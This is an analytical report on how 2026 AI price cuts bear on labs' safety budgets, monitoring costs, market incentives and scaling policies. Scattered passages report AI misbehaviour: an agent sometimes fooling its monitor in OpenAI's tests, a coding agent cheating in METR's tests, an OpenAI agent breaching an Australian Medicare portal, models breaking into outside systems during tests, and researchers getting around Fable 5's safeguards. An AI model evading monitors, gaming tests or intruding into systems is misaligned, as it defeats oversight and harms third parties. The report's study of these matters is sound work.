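Computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion, seven times the effect of the price reductions. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Short-term compute costs significantly more than the compute Anthropic buys under multi-year contracts.

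The adjusted margin excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay. It was 15%, higher than the 11% the press had reported before the amendment. Although the margin fell, adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion because Anthropic sold much more.

Lower prices may also have raised the computing bill. A price cut that attracts more use makes a lab rent more chips at short notice, as in the example. But demand for Anthropic's models was growing very fast before the cuts, and the accounts don't separate the two causes or give a gross margin. Sacra, a research site that covers private companies, calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times compute spending, but notes that this spending includes more than serving customers.

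Anthropic had plenty of money to cover the loss without cutting safety work. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year.

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion comes due in the 12 months to September 2027, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $213.8 billion of the total still depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, so Anthropic could avoid paying some of that. If sales stopped growing, the company would have to pay for the rest from its reserves or cut other spending. Safety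 work would be one of the few large items not under contract.

OpenAI probably depends more on investors than Anthropic does, since OpenAI's reported costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue. 吕 also cites market reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If investors become less willing to cover losses, a price war would put more pressure on OpenAI's safety budget than it put on Anthropic's in 2026.

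How much money a lab has doesn't determine how much it wants to spend on safety. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's original prospectus closely, thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written for potential investors, so Anthropic had a reason to reassure them about costs, and the wording doesn't necessarily mean it will spend less on safety.

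### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about a safety budget in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years.

In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

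Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's chips, because 20% of the 2023 total is a fixed amount. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its computing power had grown at the same rate, it would have been 27 times as large after three years, and the promised amount would have been about 0.7% of the total. A pledge could keep pace with capability research if it promised a share of each year's compute.

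OpenAI broke its pledge of computing power to its safety team before cheap Chinese models seriously threatened its sales. The company's revenue was growing quickly at the time, but the chips went to other uses. The case is good evidence that safety teams can be denied chips, though only weak evidence that falling prices are the cause.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. The company considers the figure conservative. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the figure excludes work that improves both capability and safety, and the separate compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

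If two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill went to research and safety took 6% of that, safety research used very roughly $400 million of compute in three months. That is about 2% of revenue and less than the $600 million effect of price reductions and discounts. Cancelling all of it would not have eliminated the quarter's operating loss, and the freed compute could have replaced at most 8% of the expensive short-term compute.

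Anthropic had little to gain financially from cutting safety compute, and it could have afforded to spend more. Doubling the safety share would have cost another $400 million, when adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion.

Computing power is harder to find than money, and a lab that wants to give safety more of it has to take it from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the paper's baseline, taking computing power from customers, and more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

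But in Gan's model, a regulator decides how much service customers can lose. To free chips for safety by cutting service, a lab in a price war would have to turn away paying customers while rivals offered them similar models. It would probably rather take the chips from research or leave safety's share unchanged.

### What labs don't disclose

No lab regularly publishes audited figures for the share of its money, chips or staff that goes to safety. Anthropic's 6% figure covers only one week, ten days before the first large price cut of the summer. Outsiders would need the same measurement from several labs, before and after their prices fell, to find out whether the price war affected safety budgets. Anthropic calls its metrics prototypes and says comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks.

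Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Each job leaves a record of which chips it used and for how long. Dean and Larsen propose that labs log every job in a database, along with the user, the model and the data, and publish totals that auditors can check.

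Dean and Larsen warn that a lab could game their basic method to hide capability research. They think auditors could limit the error to around 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, auditors could confirm a large move out of capability research but could miss a lab halving its safety work.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses published research as a substitute for unavailable budget figures. An AI model sorted the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other topics. The researchers discount comparisons with DeepMind because its list is an index of papers rather than a blog. The titles probably overstate safety's share of research at each lab, because labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and can gain good publicity by publishing safety research. The method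 also counts a short note the same as a project that took a year.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has outside experts grade companies on published evidence and answers to a survey. No company got more than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The grades are a poor guide to spending, because a company could earn a better one by publishing a better policy without hiring anyone.

### Staff and departures

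Staff numbers are almost as hard to find as budgets. Anthropic quickly doubled its safeguards staff under commercial pressure before launching Fable 5. Whether this raised its total safety effort depends on which teams those people came from. If some had been doing alignment research, the company was partly replacing long-term safety work with safeguards that it needed to sell the model.

The clearest number for OpenAI comes from 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told *Fortune* that the staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. This was one person's count, and it covered only one kind of safety work.

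More leaders have left since. Axios listed four recent departures from OpenAI in August 2026:

- Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems
- Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment
- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams
- Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who left after less than a year

Axios gave no reasons for any of the departures. Heidecke had publicly defended OpenAI's shorter testing times in 2025, so there is reason to doubt that he left in protest against them.

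Departures are weak evidence about investment unless the people leaving explain why. People also leave AI labs because they are tired, have become rich or have a better offer. A lab can lose a famous safety researcher and hire five others the same month. The numbers alone would suggest a problem only if safety staff left at a higher rate than other staff, and labs don't publish those rates. Leike's departure is more informative because he complained about a shortage of computing power, among other things, and other people described the same shortage to a reporter.

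Staff departures can affect safety work even when they aren't a measure of it. A new head of safety may need months to learn how a lab's systems work and to win arguments with product teams. The threat of departures can also protect a safety budget, as Andrew Freedman's view of OpenAI's August pause implies. He told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

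### What safeguards cost per request

Some safety costs rise with every request a customer sends. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company says it won't bill customers for the increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The money therefore has to come out of OpenAI's margin.

The invented example shows why price cuts make this harder. Monitoring that adds 20% to a serving cost of $0.10 costs $0.02 per unit. That is about 2% of the $0.90 margin at a price of $1.00, but 20% of the $0.10 margin at a price of $0.20. Because the same safeguard now takes about nine times as large a share of the margin, the lab has more reason to look for a way around it, such as monitoring only its most capable models.

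Labs can also make the safeguard cheaper. When Anthropic published its first classifiers against dangerous requests in early 2025, they added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. A year later, it reported a design that added only about 1%. The newer system runs a quick check on all traffic using signals from inside the model, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. In the example, a 1% overhead would cost a tenth of a cent per unit, or 1% of the margin even after the price cut.

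The two companies' numbers aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's classifiers detect a few kinds of dangerous content, while OpenAI's monitoring checks an agent's long series of actions for misbehavior, which takes more computation. But the drop from 23.7% to 1% shows that a safeguard's first version can be a bad guide to how much computation later versions will need.

Developers can also lose sales when their safety filters block harmless requests. The classifier that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on sale interrupted ordinary coding work more often, and some customers who run into that will try a rival's model. A lab can lose more money this way than it spends on computing for the filter, but no company publishes how many sales it loses to these mistakes.

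### Cheap models as safety tools

Falling AI prices reduce developers' margins, but they also make some safety work much cheaper. Anthropic already uses AI to monitor its own agents. One system checks actions before an agent takes them. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system reads transcripts of what agents have already done. It flags around 100,000 a week for closer review, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person.

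People couldn't read 100,000 transcripts a week without help. At 15 minutes each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or the full working week of 625 people, and would cost $1.5 million a week at $60 an hour.

Suppose instead that each transcript is 50,000 tokens long and a model reads it once. These are the weekly costs at list prices, leaving out the little that the model writes:

| Reader | Cost of reading 100,000 transcripts |
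|---|---|
| People, at $60 an hour | $1,500,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at its June 2026 price | $5,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, at its September 2026 price | $500 |

A lab that runs its own model would pay less than the list price. At $500 a week, cost is no longer a good reason to skip the check, even for a small lab or an application developer.

The check can still miss misconduct. If 100 of the transcripts contain serious misconduct and the model catches 90% of them, ten get through. Having a second model read everything costs another $500 and would cut that to one if the two models made unrelated mistakes, but models often fail on the same examples, especially if they come from the same family. A capable agent may also be able to fool the monitor, as Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests.

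Cheaper models also create more monitoring work, because customers and labs run more agents when each one costs less. If the prices of agents and monitoring both fall by 90% and use grows tenfold, total spending on monitoring stays the same, but the number of alerts that need a person's judgement grows tenfold unless the monitor gets better at ranking them.

Cheaper models also make testing cheaper, since one model can write scenarios, another can play the user, and a third can grade the result. But the lab still has to run the model it is testing, which is usually new and expensive, so a cheap grader saves little on a test where that model works for hours.

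AI could help most by doing the safety research itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Claude didn't do any of the measured work entirely by itself. Since Anthropic's own models did the rating, outsiders should treat 26% as a rough estimate until somebody else repeats the study.

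The figure covers capability research as well as safety, so it doesn't show that safety is catching up. If AI doubles the output of both, a lab that gives 6% of its research compute to safety still has the same ratio of safety to capability work, and its models improve twice as fast. Anthropic expects something close to this. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, described as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year. Anthropic warned in its November 2 filing that it might soon reach this threshold, and on November 10 it said it had reached it, based on what it expects from future models.

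Safety work would catch up with capability research only if AI helped it more. AI may do so in monitoring and large-scale testing, which consist of many small judgements that a cheap model can make. Deciding what to test for, or whether a model's good behaviour is genuine, still depends more on experienced people. A lab that saves money on reading transcripts could spend it on those people or on funding its next price cut.

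## Where the market rewards safety

Whether a lab spends its savings on safety or on another price cut depends partly on whether anyone will pay for safety. Customers will often pay to avoid harm to themselves, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers, who would suffer most from the worst things an AI model could do.

### Who bears the harm

Private harm falls on the people who buy or use a model. Third-party harm falls on somebody else.

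| Failure | Who suffers first | What the lab could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks a company's records | The company that bought it | The customer |
| An agent deletes its user's files | The user | The customer |
| An agent breaks into another organisation's system | That organisation | Money and reputation, through lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity |
| A model helps someone build a biological weapon | The public | The same, if investigators trace the weapon to the model |

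Suppose a safeguard halves a 1% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss, preventing an average of $2,500 in losses a year. If the customer would bear the loss, a well-informed customer would pay up to $2,500 a year extra for a model with the safeguard. If the loss would fall on strangers who could recover only a tenth of it from the lab, the safeguard would save the lab $250 a year. A lab that cared only about profit wouldn't spend $1,000 a year on it, even though it would prevent $2,500 of harm.

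Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure, because a company's development costs leave out part of the harm its product does to society. Their example is a model that creates sexual images of people without their consent, leaving the victims to bear the psychological and social harm. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm that is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace. Courts can make them pay, but it's often unclear whether the lab, the application developer or the user is responsible.

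A lab may not collect the full value of safety even when customers would pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies pay for the chatbot's mistakes, which both they and the lab can reduce by collecting more safety training data. The lab can charge more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the fee and gets only part of the gain.

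If the lab charges a subscription and the businesses also do some safety training of their own, the lab collects this fraction of the data that would maximise the whole industry's profit:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the lab's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its data carries over to the businesses' own tasks. If both are one half, the lab collects a quarter of the ideal amount. Charging by the token, as labs usually do with developers, lowers that fraction further because businesses then use the model less.

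Competition between the businesses generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since each gains an advantage from fewer accidents. But competition also lowers their profits, which can reduce total investment in safety. Tsoy's main model has only one lab and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't be used to predict how a price war between labs would affect safety spending.

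### What buyers will pay for

Business buyers say they care about safety, especially the safety of their own data. Kong (2025), which sells software for connecting companies to AI models, found that 31% of survey respondents named security and data privacy compliance as their top factor in choosing a provider. Data retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores, according to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026). Senior leaders surveyed by EY (2026) said they would accept higher overhead and slower rollouts to protect their data and govern autonomous systems. However, Kong and EY both sell help with these problems, and telling a survey that safety matters doesn't commit a buyer to acting on it.

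Buyers also weigh safety alongside other concerns. Gartner's buying guide, *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek*, recommends judging models by type, performance and cost, and counts safety as one of several measures of performance. Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026) reports that finance chiefs were most concerned about cost uncertainty, transparency and managing risks.

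*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimated what consumers would pay for three features of an AI assistant plan. In the experiment, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two hypothetical plans that differed in price and in these features, with the option of taking neither. Zou estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar changed people's choices, then divided each feature's effect by the effect of a dollar to get the feature's dollar value.

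| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. But people gave price as their main reason in 38% of choices, more often than any other factor, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The dollar values are therefore more useful for ranking the features than for predicting what people would spend.

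People may pay more for a firm guarantee that their data will not leak, though few real companies could offer one. In an experiment described in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), users of a personalised AI service offered more than theory predicted for a label with that guarantee.

Protecting customers' privacy can also conflict with protecting other people from misuse. To catch people who misuse a model, a lab may need to store conversations and have staff read suspicious ones, and many customers would pay to avoid this. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

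Buyers also need a way to tell which models are safe. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, had participants choose from ten AI systems, some of them bad, to help with tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Some saw each system's accuracy but not its data quality. Even this partial information improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it helped less when most systems were bad. A simple safety label could therefore help buyers. But Erlei and colleagues warn that sellers have an incentive to publish favourable facts and hide the rest, so labs probably shouldn't design the label.

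### When safety makes a better product

Some safety work pays for itself because customers want the result anyway. For example, customers who need working software don't want a coding agent that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

Flattery is a harder case, since people might prefer a model that agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in some rounds then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial view than against it. Participants found a second version, prompted to be much more flattering, less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

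Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models flattered users about as much as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no worse than older ones, so the market doesn't seem to be pushing labs towards more flattery. But the experiment had no version that flattered less than the ordinary chatbot, so users may still prefer a model that leans somewhat towards their own view.

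Most customers gain nothing when a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, and biologists with legitimate questions may find the safeguards annoying. The market can therefore penalise a developer for protecting third parties. For example, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said rivals sometimes sell against his company by pointing to its strict biology safeguards.

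### What incidents cost a lab

Governments can make a lab lose sales over risks that its customers would ignore. Anthropic lost 19 days of public sales of Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards, even though most customers had no reason to fear harm to themselves.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, a source told Axios, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic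 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which gives labs a reason to keep their safety claims accurate. But a lab could also reduce its legal risk by promising less. FTC investigations could therefore make marketing more honest without making models safer, unless the agency also treats weak safeguards as unfair to consumers.

Australia's response to an OpenAI incident shows how long it can take for a lab to face consequences. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government didn't find out until September, and OpenAI faced no public pressure over the breach in those three months because the public didn't know about it either. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia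 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that by November the government was planning tougher measures.

Investors did not seem very worried about such incidents. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, weeks after the FTC's subpoenas and months after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The sale raised $81 billion, and by the end of the month the shares were about 26% above their initial price (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*). The price might have been higher without the incidents.

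A lab's carelessness can also cost its competitors sales. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), customers can judge a whole industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one product, so careless firms benefit from other firms' higher standards. Suppose an accident costs the industry $10 billion in sales. If five labs share the loss equally, the lab that caused it loses $2 billion, but with ten labs it loses only $1 billion. Cheap imitation could weaken labs' incentive to prevent accidents by bringing more labs into the market. The paper suggests that insurers could help by vouching for individual products, and it reports that startups and established insurers such as Munich Re are beginning to offer AI insurance.

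### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a responsible lab can create incentives that the market wouldn't otherwise provide. In this race to the top, a lab publishes its safety methods so that rivals can adopt them, and shares its risk analyses so that the public can oversee the industry better. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he stresses that a race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

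Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. At a 2024 conference, Fore reports, he said that after about five candidates the rival would soon have "a team that's doing the same thing". Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

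This could work even if customers know little about safety, because experienced researchers can judge a lab's practices better than most customers can. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the companies or practices. He also asks people to give this explanation after they accept a job with him, so they may overstate how much it mattered.

Pay makes it harder to test whether Anthropic's safety work attracts employees. At the initial share price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore. A candidate could admire the company's safety work and still have gone elsewhere if the pay had been better.

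Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. Leading gives a lab more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the whole field. If a leader's example cut the risk at every lab by a quarter, the benefit would disappear once faster progress raised the remaining risk by a third. The speed-up is a real concern, since METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

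Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but hurt the company commercially. One was to hold back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, which he said probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety. It also suggests that any extra revenue these decisions brought in from customers didn't make up for the losses.

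### Did rivals copy each other?

If labs influence one another as Amodei describes, a practice should appear at one lab and then spread. This happened in several cases, though each has another possible explanation.

| Practice | First | Later | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Governments were asking for safety policies |
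| Working with embedded evaluators | Anthropic, promised in September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | The White House supported the idea |
| Disclosing break-ins by models during tests | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Both labs faced public scrutiny |
| Slowing or pausing frontier releases | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Models had become more dangerous |

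OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators is the best recent example of a rival following Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably within days of Amodei's proposal. Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October, and a month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. But the White House also advocated similar steps that autumn, and METR may have helped spread the practice by working with both companies.

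OpenAI went first in half of these cases, so a lab doesn't need Anthropic's reputation for safety to influence its rivals. Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models. By the end of November, it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI's example may have made that decision easier, but the companies' growing concern about their own models explains it at least as well.

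The order of events can't show that recruits or customers caused any of these changes. Showing that would require records of what candidates told the rival companies and how those companies responded. Amodei may well have seen this happen, but outsiders can't check how often it happened.

### Did safety make Anthropic successful?

Anthropic has grown quickly while promoting its safety work, but customers may have chosen it mainly because its models were good. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, which found that Anthropic had increased its share of these customers more than any other frontier lab since May 2025. Executives consistently cited rapid capability gains as the reason for adopting AI in software development and data analysis, where Anthropic led. Three-quarters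 of Anthropic's customers in the survey used its newest models at the time, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5.

The researchers work for a16z, an investment firm that owns a stake in OpenAI, so they had a reason to play down an OpenAI rival's reputation for safety. But their survey also found that more than a third of companies preferred closed models, partly because of data security. Closed labs therefore seem to earn some business by protecting their customers' data, even if capability matters more.

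Consumers' choices also suggest that trust has limits as a selling point. In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more. Yet only 7% of all respondents used Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of Claude, 76% of its users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, but only 41% of non-users did. Using Claude may make people trust it more, or people who trust it may be more likely to use it.

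A reputation for safety can bring in customers or recruits, but it depends mostly on work that outsiders can see. A lab can advertise a long system card or a review by a well-known evaluator more easily than a month spent securing its training systems. If it has only enough staff for one kind of work, it may choose the kind that improves its reputation, even if the other would prevent more harm.

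Karpf raises a similar concern about embedded evaluators. He argues that without government enforcement, the industry will capture the people meant to monitor it. He expects evaluators who do similar work to a lab's staff for a fraction of the pay to eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He also believes that Amodei's proposals for regulating AI all benefit Anthropic.

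METR's work in November is some evidence against this view. Just before Anthropic's share sale, METR published its finding that the company's development had sped up, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* supports part of Karpf's criticism. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Customers and recruits therefore had to accept much of METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

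## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

A lab that promises to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals do risks losing customers to those that skip them. It can reduce that risk by adding a clause that lets it drop a safeguard if a rival releases a similar model without it. Such a promise is easier to keep, but it lets the least careful company influence how careful the others are.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

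OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "high" abilities in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. For "critical" abilities, it also requires safeguards during development.

The April 2025 version also covers what happens if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

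- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it

OpenAI reasons that a careless release by another developer raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a lab's model and its safeguards stop 950 of them. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 760 of the 950 get what they want from that model. The lab's safeguards now prevent 190 cases of misuse instead of 950.

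But if the lab dropped its safeguards, the number of successful misusers would still rise 23%, from 810 to 1,000. The framework doesn't define a meaningful increase in risk, so it's unclear whether OpenAI could use the clause in such a case.

The argument also applies only to misuse. If a lab's own agents break into another company's systems, the harm is just as great whether or not a rival is careless. But the clause covers every area the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself, where the main danger is losing control of the model.

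Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival stops two labs with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely. But the clause ties the minimum to whichever lab has the weakest safeguards, and an open-weight release could make the lower minimum permanent, because nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. If the rival's model is closed, the rival can add safeguards later, and OpenAI could then restore its own.

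OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, but rivals can also affect its decisions less visibly. Under the framework, the company's safety advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this affects the group's judgment. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

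OpenAI's best-known decision under the framework was to add safeguards and delay Astra. In August 2026, during the delay, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios reported that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI still used the existing version when it rated Astra critical on September 1. OpenAI could use the rewrite to define what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, or to limit the clause to misuse.

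### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, made no exception for what rivals did. The company committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

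Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve alone the result they all want. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

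An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. It mostly covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
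| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless or secretive | Nothing specific |

The last row isn't in the policy but follows from the other rows. It describes the situation in late 2026 fairly well. Anthropic said in November that it had reached its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. OpenAI was too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead, and Anthropic can't easily find out how safe every competitor is. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

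Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and in November it did pause the general release of new advanced models, which its policy probably didn't require. But outsiders can't rely on restraint that a company is free to abandon, especially once a rival starts taking its customers.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement on November 18, 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that its signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to the statement, Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitment.

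Anthropic's policy supports part of that criticism. It states that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a responsible lab pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company expects to break under pressure falsely reassures the public, and the new version at least lets people know what to expect.

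The policy is also easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its board has to approve each change, and the company has to publish it by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see a promise getting weaker but can't stop it.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. According to ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before a model with dangerous abilities goes on general release. The latest version, from April 2026, raised the standard for protecting models against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes that change but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with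 limited outside accountability.

DeepMind shares its competitors' view that one lab can do only a limited amount to make frontier AI safe. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the framework's previous version, quotes the company as calling the safety of frontier models "a global public good" that companies protect best by acting together. People benefit from a public good whether or not they contribute to it, so everyone is tempted to let others provide it. Governments usually deal with that problem by making everyone contribute.

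### The campaign to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Within weeks, their employers were competing harder by cutting prices.

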